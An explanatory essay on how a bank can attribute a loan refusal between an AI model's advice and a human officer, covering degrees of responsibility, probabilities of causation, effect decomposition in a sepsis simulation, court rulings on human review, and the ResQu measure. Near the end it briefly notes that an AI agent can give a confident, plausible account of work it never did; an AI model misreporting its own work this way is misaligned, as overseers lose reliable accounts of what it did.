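Under the definition so far, an action either is a cause or isn't. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) adds a degree of responsibility. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for that person's action to become a but-for cause. Someone who voted for the winner of an 11–0 election has a degree of 1/6, because five other voters would have to switch sides before that vote became decisive. In a 6–5 election, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

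Suppose the bank sends each large loan to two reviewers, either of whom can refuse it, and both refuse the same loan. The first reviewer's refusal becomes decisive once the investigator changes one fact, the second reviewer's refusal. So k is 1, and each reviewer has a degree of 1/2. If only one of them had refused, that reviewer would have a degree of 1. If the bank refused loans only when both reviewers did, both would have a degree of 1.

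These numbers are not shares of the outcome, since two people can each have a degree of 1. The cautious officer's judgement and the model's advice each have a degree of 1/2, but telling the applicant that the model was "50% responsible" would be misleading. The measure also makes responsibility easy to dilute. If ten reviewers all refuse, each has a degree of 1/10, even if each was as careless as a reviewer working alone. Miller reports that the measure predicts fairly well how people assign responsibility within groups, but it could still be an unfair basis for discipline.

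Blame, in Chockler and Halpern's sense, also depends on what the person believed. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the person considered possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. If the first reviewer thought there was an 80% chance that the second would also refuse, the first reviewer's degree of blame is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates how much blame and responsibility can differ with a firing squad in which only one rifle is loaded. A marksman who is wrongly certain that his rifle is loaded has a degree of blame of 1 by his own beliefs, although his degree of responsibility for the death is 0.

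### What would the officer have done with different advice?

All of this assumes that the investigator knows how the officer would have reacted to other advice, which in practice the bank has to estimate. It could run a randomised trial in which officers review old files similar to the applicant's and see, at random, advice to refuse or to approve. Suppose officers in such a trial refuse 90% of files when the advice is to refuse and 30% when it is to approve.

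In the trial, changing the advice changes the refusal rate by 60 percentage points. But in the applicant's case, the model advised refusal and the officer refused, so the question is how likely the officer would have been to approve the loan with the opposite advice. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) calls this the probability of necessity. The trial can only set limits on it, because no officer can see the same file for the first time with both kinds of advice.

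For any given file, an officer might refuse under either advice, approve under either advice, follow the advice, or do the opposite of it. In every 100 cases, those where the officer would refuse under either advice and those where the officer would follow the advice must add up to 90, because these are the cases that end in refusal when the advice is to refuse. Those where the officer would refuse under either advice and those where the officer would do the opposite must add up to 30, because these end in refusal when the advice is to approve. The number of cases where the officer would do the opposite therefore determines the other three numbers. It can't be more than 10, because these cases end in approval when the advice is to refuse, and only 10 in 100 do.

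| Pattern | If there are no contrary cases | If there are 10 contrary cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses under either advice | 30 | 20 |
| Follows the advice | 60 | 70 |
| Approves under either advice | 10 | 0 |
| Does the opposite | 0 | 10 |

The advice was necessary for a refusal only when the officer followed it, which happened in 60 to 70 of the 90 refusals. The probability of necessity is therefore between 60/90 = 0.67 and 70/90 = 0.78. Written with the two refusal rates, Tian and Pearl's limits are

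(0.90 − 0.30) / 0.90 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ 0.70 / 0.90

where 0.70 is the approval rate when the advice is to approve. In general, the upper limit uses the smaller of that approval rate and the refusal rate of 0.90, and the lower limit is zero if the advice doesn't raise the refusal rate.

If no officer ever does the opposite of the advice, the answer is exactly 0.67. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It sounds reasonable for loan officers, but an officer who distrusts the model's advice on self-employed applicants might violate it.

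The same table gives a different figure for the colleague who got the loan. Suppose the model recommended approval and the officer approved the loan. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the officer would have refused if the model had recommended refusal, and it lies between 60/70 = 0.86 and 1. Tian and Pearl explain that necessity concerns a specific event, while sufficiency concerns the general tendency of one kind of event to produce another, and they think a good explanation should take both into account.

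### When the trial misleads

The limits of 0.67 and 0.78 also require the advice in the real case to have been as good as random, a much harder assumption to defend. A working model advises refusal mostly on weak applications, many of which the officer would have refused anyway. Tian and Pearl show that without this assumption, a trial alone puts no limits on the probability of necessity, so the bank needs ordinary records as well.

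Suppose the model advises on 100 ordinary files of the same kind. It advises refusal on 50, and officers refuse 48 of them. It advises approval on the other 50, and officers refuse 5 of them. According to the trial, officers would refuse 30 of the 100 if the model always advised approval. Five of those 30 are among the files where it did advise approval, so the other 25 must be among the 50 where it advised refusal. Officers would have approved the remaining 25 of those 50 if the model had advised approval. They approved at most 2 of these anyway, so 23 to 25 of the 48 actual refusals would have been approvals with different advice. The probability of necessity is now between 0.48 and 0.52.

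This could decide a lawsuit. Courts have often treated a doubled risk as enough for legal responsibility, because if exposure was as good as random, the probability of necessity (the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the exposure) is then above one half. In the trial, advice to refuse tripled the refusal rate. But when the ordinary records were included, neither the bank nor the applicant could show that, more likely than not, the refusal would not have happened without the advice.

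The correction can also go the other way. In Tian and Pearl's invented case, a man dies after taking a drug, and the manufacturer points to a trial in which 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. Alone, these figures suggest that the drug caused only an eighth of the deaths among patients who took it. However, among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who didn't. At the trial's rate of 14 in 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among non-users account for all of them, so anyone who died after choosing the drug would have survived without it. The probability that the drug was necessary for the man's death is therefore 1. Real data will rarely match this exactly.

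A bank can't easily get data this good. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out that the method needs two sets of data about comparable people, one in which the exposure was random and one in which it arose naturally, as it did for the person in question. A bank could give officers random advice in a trial on old files, but officers who know the files are old may behave differently than they would with real applicants. Giving random advice on live applications would avoid that problem, but it would sometimes mislead officers about real people's loans, which would be hard to justify.

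According to the same paper, if the log doesn't establish whether the recommendation was on the screen before the officer decided, the bank has to multiply the probability of necessity by the probability that it was, given that the officer refused. If that second probability is 80%, the range of 0.67 to 0.78 falls to between 0.53 and 0.62.

### A rate is not knowledge of this officer

Even a perfect trial only describes a group of cases. Its results would look the same if every officer were moderately open to persuasion, or if 30% of officers refused everything, 60% always followed the advice and 10% approved everything. If the officers were split this way, the advice was certainly necessary if the applicant's officer always followed it and certainly unnecessary if the officer refused everything, so the figure of 0.67 wouldn't be true of any individual applicant.

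The bank can narrow the limits by using facts about the case. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) does this with other characteristics that the studies measured. Suppose that for trial files with savings below 5, officers refused 95% when advised to refuse and 80% when advised to approve. The probability of necessity for those files would be only 0.16 to 0.21. The applicant has savings of 4, so this result is more relevant than the one from the overall trial, and it points to the opposite conclusion. Data on this officer's decisions would also help, although a single officer may have handled too few similar files to give a reliable rate. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows the limits by using whatever parts of the causal structure the investigator already knows.

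The bank would get the best evidence by asking officers to enter a provisional decision before they see the recommendation. If the officer entered "approve", saw advice to refuse and then refused without receiving any new information, the advice almost certainly changed the decision. A provisional "refuse" is harder to interpret. It shows that the officer leaned towards refusal without advice, but advice to approve might still have changed the officer's mind.

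The bank also cannot promise that savings of 16 would have led to approval, because no one saw what the officer would have done in that case. It can be certain that the recommendation would have changed, but it can only estimate the decision. Officers in the trial refused 30% of files even when the advice was to approve. The applicant's chances might be better than this suggests, because the trial changed only the advice, while higher savings would also have improved the file that the officer read.

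### Decisions that take several steps

A loan decision may also involve several exchanges between an AI agent and a loan officer. Suppose the agent asks for two more bank statements, the officer takes the request as a sign of trouble and examines the file more closely, and the agent then changes its recommendation because of a note the officer typed. A different first request would have altered everything that followed, so a single figure for the request's effect would include the officer's reactions.

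*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates out a clinician's reactions to an AI's recommendations in a simulation of sepsis treatment. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight treatments, and the simulated clinician accepts it or substitutes another. The treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves hospital before then. After a failure, the investigator can ask whether a different recommendation would have saved the patient. But a different recommendation may look better only because the clinician would have overridden it.

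To measure how much of an AI action's effect passes through the clinician, the method compares versions of events:

1. The AI recommends the alternative treatment, and everything afterwards follows naturally.
2. The AI recommends what it actually did, and everything happens as it really happened.
3. The AI makes all its actual recommendations, but the clinician acts as they would have acted in the first version.

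The clinician-specific effect is the difference in the patient's chance of survival between the third version and what really happened.

The experiment used 100 failed treatments for each of several levels of the clinician's trust in the AI. The team looked for single actions that, if changed, would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points, and found 9,197 such actions. At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. So even when the AI's action seemed to make nearly all the difference, much of that difference often came from how the clinician would have responded. With full trust, the clinician never overrides the AI, so the effect correctly falls to zero. An older method that follows paths through the causal diagram could still give the clinician a positive score in that case.

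Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the whole effect of an action into parts. In their main example, the treatment fails after the clinician follows the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the chance of success would have been 82%. The method first separates the part of this effect that passes through later actions from the part that passes through the patient's condition. It then divides the first part between the clinician and the AI using the Shapley value, the rule SHAP uses for a model's inputs.

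| Part of the effect | Share of the 82% |
|---|---|
| Changes in the patient's condition | 54.4% |
| How the AI would have responded later | 26.5% |
| How the clinician would have responded later | 19.1% |

The paper uses this to refine how it assigns blame. The clinician might reasonably have foreseen the effect on the patient and their own later choices, but not how an unfamiliar AI system would respond. On that view, the clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame for the action, which is the total minus the AI's part. This subtraction depends on a moral judgement about what a clinician should foresee, and the method can't provide that judgement.

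A larger test used 600 failed treatments and 8,728 alternative actions. When the team calculated the clinician's and the AI's effects separately, the sum differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. The Shapley method is designed to make the separate effects add up to the joint effect, so a matching sum is not evidence that they are correct.

Another experiment shows a problem for systems that only give advice. A language model plans a delivery task, and two software agents carry it out. When the experimenters force one agent to pick up a different object, the planner changes its instructions, but it gets a score of zero because it can't act on the environment directly. A model that can only advise a loan officer would also get zero for its later recommendations, even if the officer followed them all. The AI in the sepsis simulation gets a share of the score because its treatment goes ahead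 unless the clinician overrides it. A bank could therefore shift the whole score to its officers by requiring them to click "confirm" on each recommendation.

All these figures also depend on an assumption about which random events would have stayed the same after a different action. This can't be determined from the data, so Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that for each variable, a larger chance factor can only move the result in one direction along a fixed order. In a test where they knew the true model, assuming the wrong order caused large errors. The sepsis results barely changed when they tried five other orders, but they acknowledge that assumptions of this kind are often violated in practice.

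The simulated clinician also has only a single trust setting, which determines how often it overrides the AI, whatever the patient's condition. These experiments therefore test the mathematics but can't show how real clinicians behave. To use the method, a bank would need a good simulator of its own officers, which it probably doesn't have.

### Modelling the person and reading the log

In *Extending Causal Models from Machines into Humans*, Kacianka, Ibrahim and colleagues (2019) try to represent the person in more detail in the causal model. They combine engineering diagrams of how a car can fail or be attacked with a psychological model of a driver merging onto a motorway. The driver model breaks the manoeuvre into tasks, such as checking the left mirror and watching the car in front. It describes successful driving, so they had to convert it by hand into a model of what goes wrong when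 the driver omits a task.

A similar model of the loan officer might include opening the file, finding the savings figure, comparing it with the lending rules and deciding. The log could show whether the officer opened the file, but probably not whether they compared the figure with the rules. Kacianka and colleagues describe the same problem with drivers. Engineers can monitor a machine in as much detail as they like, but their observations of people are "incomplete and fuzzy". Eye-tracking in a car may show that the driver looked in the mirror, but a motorcyclist's helmet hides even that. A model of how drivers usually behave can't show what a particular driver did.

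Kacianka and colleagues' example also shows how easily a modelling choice can determine what counts as a cause. In one scenario, a car with automatic collision avoidance hits the car in front. They write that this requires both a system failure and a driver error, which would make each a but-for cause. In their published equations, though, either one is enough for a collision, so when both occur, neither is a but-for cause. The modeller can also give precedence to either the driver's failure or the system's, depending on who was supposed to be in charge. They see this as a way to make such assumptions explicit, which is an advantage only if someone outside the company can see them.

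This work is useful to a bank because it allows an explanation to go beyond "human error." Kacianka and colleagues imagine that Suzy is a soldier who threw her rock because the army had trained her to throw at any bottle she saw. Her training then belongs in the explanation too. Likewise, if the bank trained its officers to accept the model's advice unless they had a documented reason not to, that training helps to explain the click.

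Software is easier to analyse than people because an investigator can rerun it with parts removed. Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, use such reruns to find causes in the log of several programs that exchange messages. They first look for the smallest opening part of the log that is enough to reproduce the failure, then remove any steps that only allowed another program to continue and whose content made no difference.

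In one example, a user's program asks three notaries whether a server's security key is genuine and accepts the majority's answer. All three falsely vouch for an attacker's key, and the attacker gets into the account. The program waits for three replies, but two false ones would have been enough. The method therefore finds three separate causes, and in each one a different notary's answer is irrelevant. Each cause also includes the user's program, even though it followed the rules.

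This kind of analysis could show that the bank's AI agent had to wait for three documents but that only the savings statement affected its recommendation. The definition covers a simple programming language without branches or loops, so it would need more work to fit a real banking system.

Datta and colleagues also distinguish causing a failure from breaking the rules. In their example, from the film *Flight*, a pilot flies after drinking and taking cocaine, and the plane goes into a dive. The pilot broke the rules, but the plane dived because maintenance staff had not replaced a part. Similarly, if the bank requires officers to spend five minutes on each file, the officer who spent 40 seconds broke that rule. The short review may justify disciplinary action, but it caused the refusal only if a longer one would have led to approval.

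### Causes outside the case

The model and the officer both acted on this application, but choices other people made months earlier may have mattered more to the outcome. The bank can test some of those choices.

| Earlier choice | How it could have led to the refusal | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At 0.48 or lower, the same score would have led to advice to approve | Apply another threshold to the logged score |
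| Training data | The model may have learned from a period when few people with small savings got loans | Retrain without the suspect data and score the application again |
| Screen | A red "refuse" and a savings statement behind two menus may discourage disagreement | Randomly assign different screens in a trial |
| Staffing | Officers with too many files may not have time to read them | Randomly assign different workloads in a trial |

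The threshold is the easiest cause to establish, because the bank can prove with one comparison that it was a but-for cause of the advice to refuse. Whether it was also a but-for cause of the refusal again depends on whether the officer would have refused without that advice. Trials of screens and workloads, like the trial of advice, give rates for groups of cases and cannot establish what caused this refusal.

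A causal model can easily leave such choices out. Kacianka and colleagues describe how, in every model, the modeller chooses not to explain the causes of some variables. If the bank writes the threshold of 0.60 into an equation as a fixed number, the analysis can't identify it as a cause, and the officer or the applicant's savings will seem to explain everything. Kacianka and colleagues discuss the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was busy monitoring the system. The developers had disabled the car's collision avoidance because it interfered with the computer's control. A model that included only the car and the driver on that night would leave out this decision.

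### What the bank can write

The wording should depend on which of these questions the bank has evidence to answer. How much people contribute on average overall doesn't show how much a person contributed to a particular decision.

| Wording | Evidence the bank needs |
|---|---|
| "The officer departed from the model's advice." | A log of the recommendation and a different action |
| "The model advised refusal, and an officer confirmed it." | A log of the recommendation and the confirmation |
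| "The advice changed the officer's decision." | A provisional approval before the officer saw the advice, then a refusal with no new information in between |
| "The officer already intended to refuse before seeing the advice." | A provisional refusal with a time that the officer couldn't alter later |
| "The advice and the officer's own judgement both contributed." | Good evidence that the officer formed a judgement and also took the advice into account |
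| "In similar cases, the advice probably made the difference." | A trial and ordinary records that together put the probability of necessity above one half |
| "We cannot determine whether the officer would have refused without the advice." | A record of what the bank checked, and why it was not enough |

The first two describe what happened without claiming the advice caused anything. Even an override doesn't prove the advice had no influence, since an officer might refuse a loan partly because the model's recommendation to approve it seemed too strong. The statement about similar cases should include the range and the assumptions behind it, so the applicant doesn't mistake it for a finding about their own officer.

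If the bank in the invented loan case has only the score, the threshold, the confirmation after 40 seconds and the note, it can write: "Our model scored your application at 0.48, below the 0.60 we require, so it recommended refusal. An officer who could have approved the loan confirmed the refusal and gave insufficient savings as the reason. With savings of 16 and no other changes, the model would have recommended approval, but an officer would still have made the decision. We cannot determine whether the officer would have refused your application without the model's recommendation."

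## When is it accurate to say that a human made the decision?

A bank that can't determine what its officer would have done without the model's advice may still want to say that "an officer made the final decision". In one sense this is true of the invented loan refusal, because the bank didn't refuse the loan until the officer clicked "confirm". But most applicants will take the sentence to mean that somebody considered their application and could have decided differently. Courts and legislatures have had to decide how much human involvement this second meaning requires, because some duties apply only when no person was really involved.

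### SCHUFA: the score was already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

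In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to cover calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. On the effects, it relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

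The Court was also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic to OQ, and the lender generally couldn't explain it because it doesn't have the information.

Under the judgment, a refusal can involve an automated decision at the scoring company followed by a human decision at the bank, so "an officer made the final decision" may be true and still be no defence. It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to a bank that runs its own model, since that bank does have the information. The CJEU gave no percentage for "almost all". In the invented bank's ordinary records, officers refused 48 of the 50 applicants the model advised against, which would probably qualify.

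### Uber and Ola: a team in Krakow

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts because it concluded that they had committed fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of that case, Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and never heard their side. Uber argued that people had made the decisions, because members of its risk team in Krakow investigated each case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud.

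The court asked whether the team's involvement was meaningful and found that Uber had not shown it to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a temporarily blocked driver and then decided whether to make the block permanent. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had wrongly rejected three drivers' information requests, while the fourth driver's claim lacked sufficient support. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that the court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

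The other cases were about more routine matters. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud probability scores among the decisions that met the test for automated decisions. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the Ola case, the drivers' request covered that company's fraud probability score. So the Amsterdam court had treated a score as a decision eight months before the SCHUFA judgment.

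Uber could say who the reviewers were and where they worked, but its evidence was still not enough to win the case. A bank in the same position would need records of what its officers examined and examples of cases where their review changed something.

### California and Colorado

The automated-decision rules in California's privacy regulations cover technology that a business uses to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules don't apply, and the consumer has no right of access under them. The conditions don't include a minimum review time or a minimum number of disagreements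 with the output.

Colorado's test depends instead on whether the technology's output "materially influences" the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's act excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses, so a tool that only organises the file for the officer would fall outside it, while one that adds a recommendation probably wouldn't. The officer's diligence matters under this test only if it means that the output had no effect.

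The act does define "meaningful human review", but for the review that a consumer can request after a refusal. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence, have enough information to understand the output's intended use and limitations, and not "default to the system output". The last requirement will be hard to check in a single case, because a reviewer who agrees with the model after careful thought reaches the same result as one who defaults to it.

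| Test | What it asks | The invented refusal |
|---|---|---|
| SCHUFA | Does the lender draw strongly on the score? | Probably, but the bank produced the score itself |
| Amsterdam | Can the company show that its staff did more than a symbolic act? | 40 seconds and a two-word note are weak evidence |
| California | Did a person understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the result? | The officer had the authority, but the bank would have to prove the rest |
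| Colorado | Was the output more than a trivial factor, and did it affect the outcome? | Probably, however carefully the officer worked |

### Measuring the human share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose answering this question with a number between 0 and 1 instead of yes or no. The number measures how unpredictable the result remains once the automation's output is known, and they treat this remaining unpredictability as the person's unique contribution.

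The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0, and a yes-or-no outcome that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1. If the chance of refusal is p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For a model that advises and a person who decides, the formula is

human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Z is the decision, Y is the model's output, and H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the decision that remains once Y is known. The result is 0 if the output completely determines the decision and 1 if the decision is independent of the output.

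In the bank's invented trial, officers refused 90% of files when the advice was to refuse and 30% when it was to approve. Suppose that both recommendations were equally common:

1. Officers refused 60% of all files, which gives an entropy of 0.971.
2. After advice to refuse, the entropy is 0.469. After advice to approve, it is 0.881.
3. The average of those two figures is 0.675.
4. The human share is 0.675 / 0.971 = 0.70.

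The numerator can also be written as H(Z, Y) − H(Y), the joint uncertainty of the decision and output minus the uncertainty of the output. The 2018 paper gives this formula correctly, but two later papers on the model misprint it, subtracting the uncertainty of the decision instead. With these figures, the misprinted version would give 0.73.

### What 70% does and doesn't mean

A letter stating that "our officers account for 70% of our decisions" would mislead the applicant. In the same trial, the estimated probability that the advice was necessary for a refusal was 0.67 to 0.78, assuming the advice was as good as randomly assigned. The two results are compatible because the 70% describes how well the advice predicts decisions across all files, while the probability of necessity concerns only files that ended in refusal after advice to refuse.

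About two-thirds of the remaining uncertainty comes from files the model recommended approving, where officers' decisions were much harder to predict. That uncertainty doesn't apply to the applicant's case, because the model recommended against approval.

The human share also depends on which files the officers review. In the bank's ordinary records, officers refused 48 of 50 applications after advice to refuse and 5 of 50 after advice to approve. The formula gives a human share of 0.36 for these records, about half the trial's figure, for the same kind of officers. In these records the model advised refusal mostly on weak applications, so its advice predicts the decisions well even where it didn't cause them, and the measure attributes all of that agreement to the model. An officer who studies every file and always reaches the model's conclusion independently gets a share of zero.

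The opposite mistake is to treat everything the model's advice doesn't account for as human judgement. Suppose a model advises on 100 files, recommending each of two outcomes for 50 of them, and is wrong about five files in each group. One officer finds those ten errors and overrides them. Another overrides five files in each group at random. Both have a human share of 0.47, but the first officer leaves no errors, while the second leaves 18 on average, nine made by the model and nine new ones. An officer who ignored the model and tossed a coin for each file would get the maximum share of 1.

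Douer and Meyer can attribute the remainder to the person because their model assumes that the combined system has no internal noise. In a bank, the remainder could also come from the officer's fatigue, a document that arrived late or differences between branches. Their general formula also conditions on everything the automation received and computed, including the score. If officers refuse more readily at a score of 0.20 than at 0.55, a calculation that uses only the recommendations will overstate the human share.

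The measure is meant for system design. Douer and Meyer describe it as an average over future events, unlike the 1/(k+1) degree of responsibility, which looks back at one known outcome. If time plays no part, their measure also gives the same result whether a person must approve each action or can only stop it. Baum and Laux, however, see a change in the person's causal role between those two arrangements. The applicant therefore can't tell from a share of 0.70 whether the officer acted or merely failed to object.

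### Experiments with rectangles

The 2018 paper also predicts how large the share should be for a rational person who knows how accurate the system is. Its example is a weapon that classifies objects as targets, with an operator who can overrule it. If the operator and the system have the same priorities and the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20%. The share is larger if their priorities differ a lot, because a rational operator then relies less on even a very accurate system.

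Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students. The students played quality inspectors who had to decide whether an item was defective from the length of a rectangle. Defective items were longer on average, but their lengths overlapped with those of intact items. A red or green square showed how a classification system had classified the same item. For half of the students, the lengths overlapped a lot, which made it hard for them to identify defective items by length. The overlap was smaller for the other half.

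Each student did 100 trials with a system that classified 69% of items correctly and 100 with one that classified 87% correctly. Only the second half of each set counted. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Afterwards they answered three questions about their own contribution, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Student's own rating |
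|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 69% correct | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | 87% correct | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | 69% correct | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | 87% correct | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The shares moved in the predicted direction, but the weak students contributed nearly four times as much as they should have when they used the better system. As a result, they and the system together scored 2.0 on the experimenters' scale for telling good items from bad, while the system alone scored 2.3, so they would have done better by always obeying the colored square.

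A second experiment gave 30 weak students two versions of the better system. The first matched their priorities. The second favored catching defects so strongly that it flagged almost all of them, along with 65% of the good items. The model predicted that the students' share would be 12% with the first version and 73% with the second, and the measured shares were 43% and 85%. The students rated their own contribution at 2.3 with the first version and 4.2 with the second.

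Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. However, a correlation shows only that the two sets of figures rise and fall together, and one prediction was wrong by 34 percentage points. The ratings also followed the measured shares closely (0.94), although they depended most on how good the students thought the system was. The percentages may not apply to a bank, because the participants were mostly engineering students looking at rectangles, while a loan officer has a file to read, a manager to satisfy and dozens of applicants waiting.

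### A cheese factory

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the measure to an Israeli dairy. When an alert indicates that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor in one of the 30 containers fails and reports a full container as empty.

The operator can walk over and check the container, but this takes 15 minutes and delays production, at an average cost of 750 shekels. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 on average. Operators estimated that they could correctly judge from memory whether a container was empty 90% of the time. The alert is right 99.975% of the time. Even when an operator believes that the container still holds milk, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Checking it would then waste about 748 shekels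 on average, compared with 11 for obeying the alert. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, which gives the operator a share of zero.

The team then presented five members of staff with a case in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought that the action was mostly correct and that the operator in the case bore little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker put most or all of the responsibility on that operator.

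Five people are too few to show how common that reaction is. The four weren't simply confused, though, because the milk would have survived if the operator had checked, which makes pressing the button a but-for cause of the loss. The operator's average share was still zero. "The operator made the decision" is literally true, but someone who reads only that will probably assume that the operator made a mistake.

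### Do overrides make decisions better?

Evidence from real workplaces is mixed, partly because it is hard to find out whether an override was right. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid a loan that an officer approved against the model's advice, but it never learns whether an applicant refused against that advice would have repaid.

Some overseers hardly ever change what the software recommends. Niklas's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019) describes job centres where software sorted unemployed people into categories that affected the help they could get. Clerks could change the category, so the job centres could truthfully have told those people that a clerk had the final word, but clerks changed it in fewer than one in 100 cases.

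Overriding an algorithm more often doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's advice on bail. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

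*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary results from a randomised trial of bail cases, in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Seeing it did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, but following it automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to the judge. The findings on bail concern different courts and tools, so they don't contradict each other. Because they differ, a bank can't rely on a general result about human oversight and has to check its own officers' decisions.

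### Signs of real review

A bank that wants to say more than "an officer confirmed the refusal" can offer four kinds of evidence, all of which can mislead.

The officer made the decision only if they had the authority to approve the loan. This condition is the easiest to satisfy on paper. If confirming the system's recommendation takes one click while overriding it takes a written justification and a manager's signature, the officer has less authority than the job description suggests. Douer and Meyer describe a "double bind" in which people have a duty but not enough power to carry it out. The bank should check whether officers on the same team have recently overridden the system, and what happened when they did.

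An officer who phones the applicant, or reads a letter the model never received, can add information the model didn't have, which is evidence that a human made the decision. Opening the savings statement is weaker evidence if the model already used the same figure, though it could still reveal a mistake in the data. A log of opened documents doesn't show that anybody read them, and an officer who has already seen "refuse" may read them looking for confirmation. More information doesn't always improve decisions. The weak students had their own view of each rectangle, and the weight they gave it lowered their scores.

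The time an officer spent on a file is more useful for showing that they didn't review it properly than for showing that they did. Nobody can read 30 pages of bank statements in 40 seconds, so if the decision depended on those pages, the officer didn't review it properly. But 40 seconds may be enough for a file with one disqualifying fact on the first page. Spending ten minutes on a file is very weak evidence of a proper review. An average across all files is even less useful to the applicant, because officers may spend most of their time on a few difficult cases.

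If the override rate is zero, meaning officers never depart from the model's advice, the claim that they decide for themselves needs other support. They may be rubber-stamping, or the model may be good enough that careful officers rarely disagree. Even a rate that looks healthy can come from random overrides, like those of the second officer in the example of 100 files. The overall rate can also differ from the rate for recommendations to refuse, which is the relevant one for a refused applicant. In the bank's ordinary records, officers overrode 7 of 100 recommendations, but only 2 of the 50 recommendations to refuse. The rate is also easy to manipulate, since a manager could ask each officer for a few overrides a month.

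The bank can make this evidence harder to fake by sometimes including test files with clearly wrong advice and recording how many the officers catch. That would measure whether officers can correct the model, which the override rate doesn't. The test files must not belong to real applicants, and officers may become more alert once they know about them. A good result would support the statement "our officers usually catch clear errors in the model's advice", but it wouldn't establish that the officer was paying attention during those 40 seconds.

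## Can the people and AI systems involved give their own reasons reliably?

The bank can ask the officer what happened during those 40 seconds. The officer already gave one reason, typing "insufficient savings" when confirming the refusal. If an AI agent prepared the recommendation, the bank can ask the agent too, and will probably get a clear and confident reply. These answers are self-reports, accounts that a person or system gives of its own actions or reasons. But people can be sincere and still wrong about why they did something, and an AI system can produce a plausible account of work it never did.

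### Stockings, detergent and a cold teacher

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a study presented as a consumer survey. Interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave position as a reason. When asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

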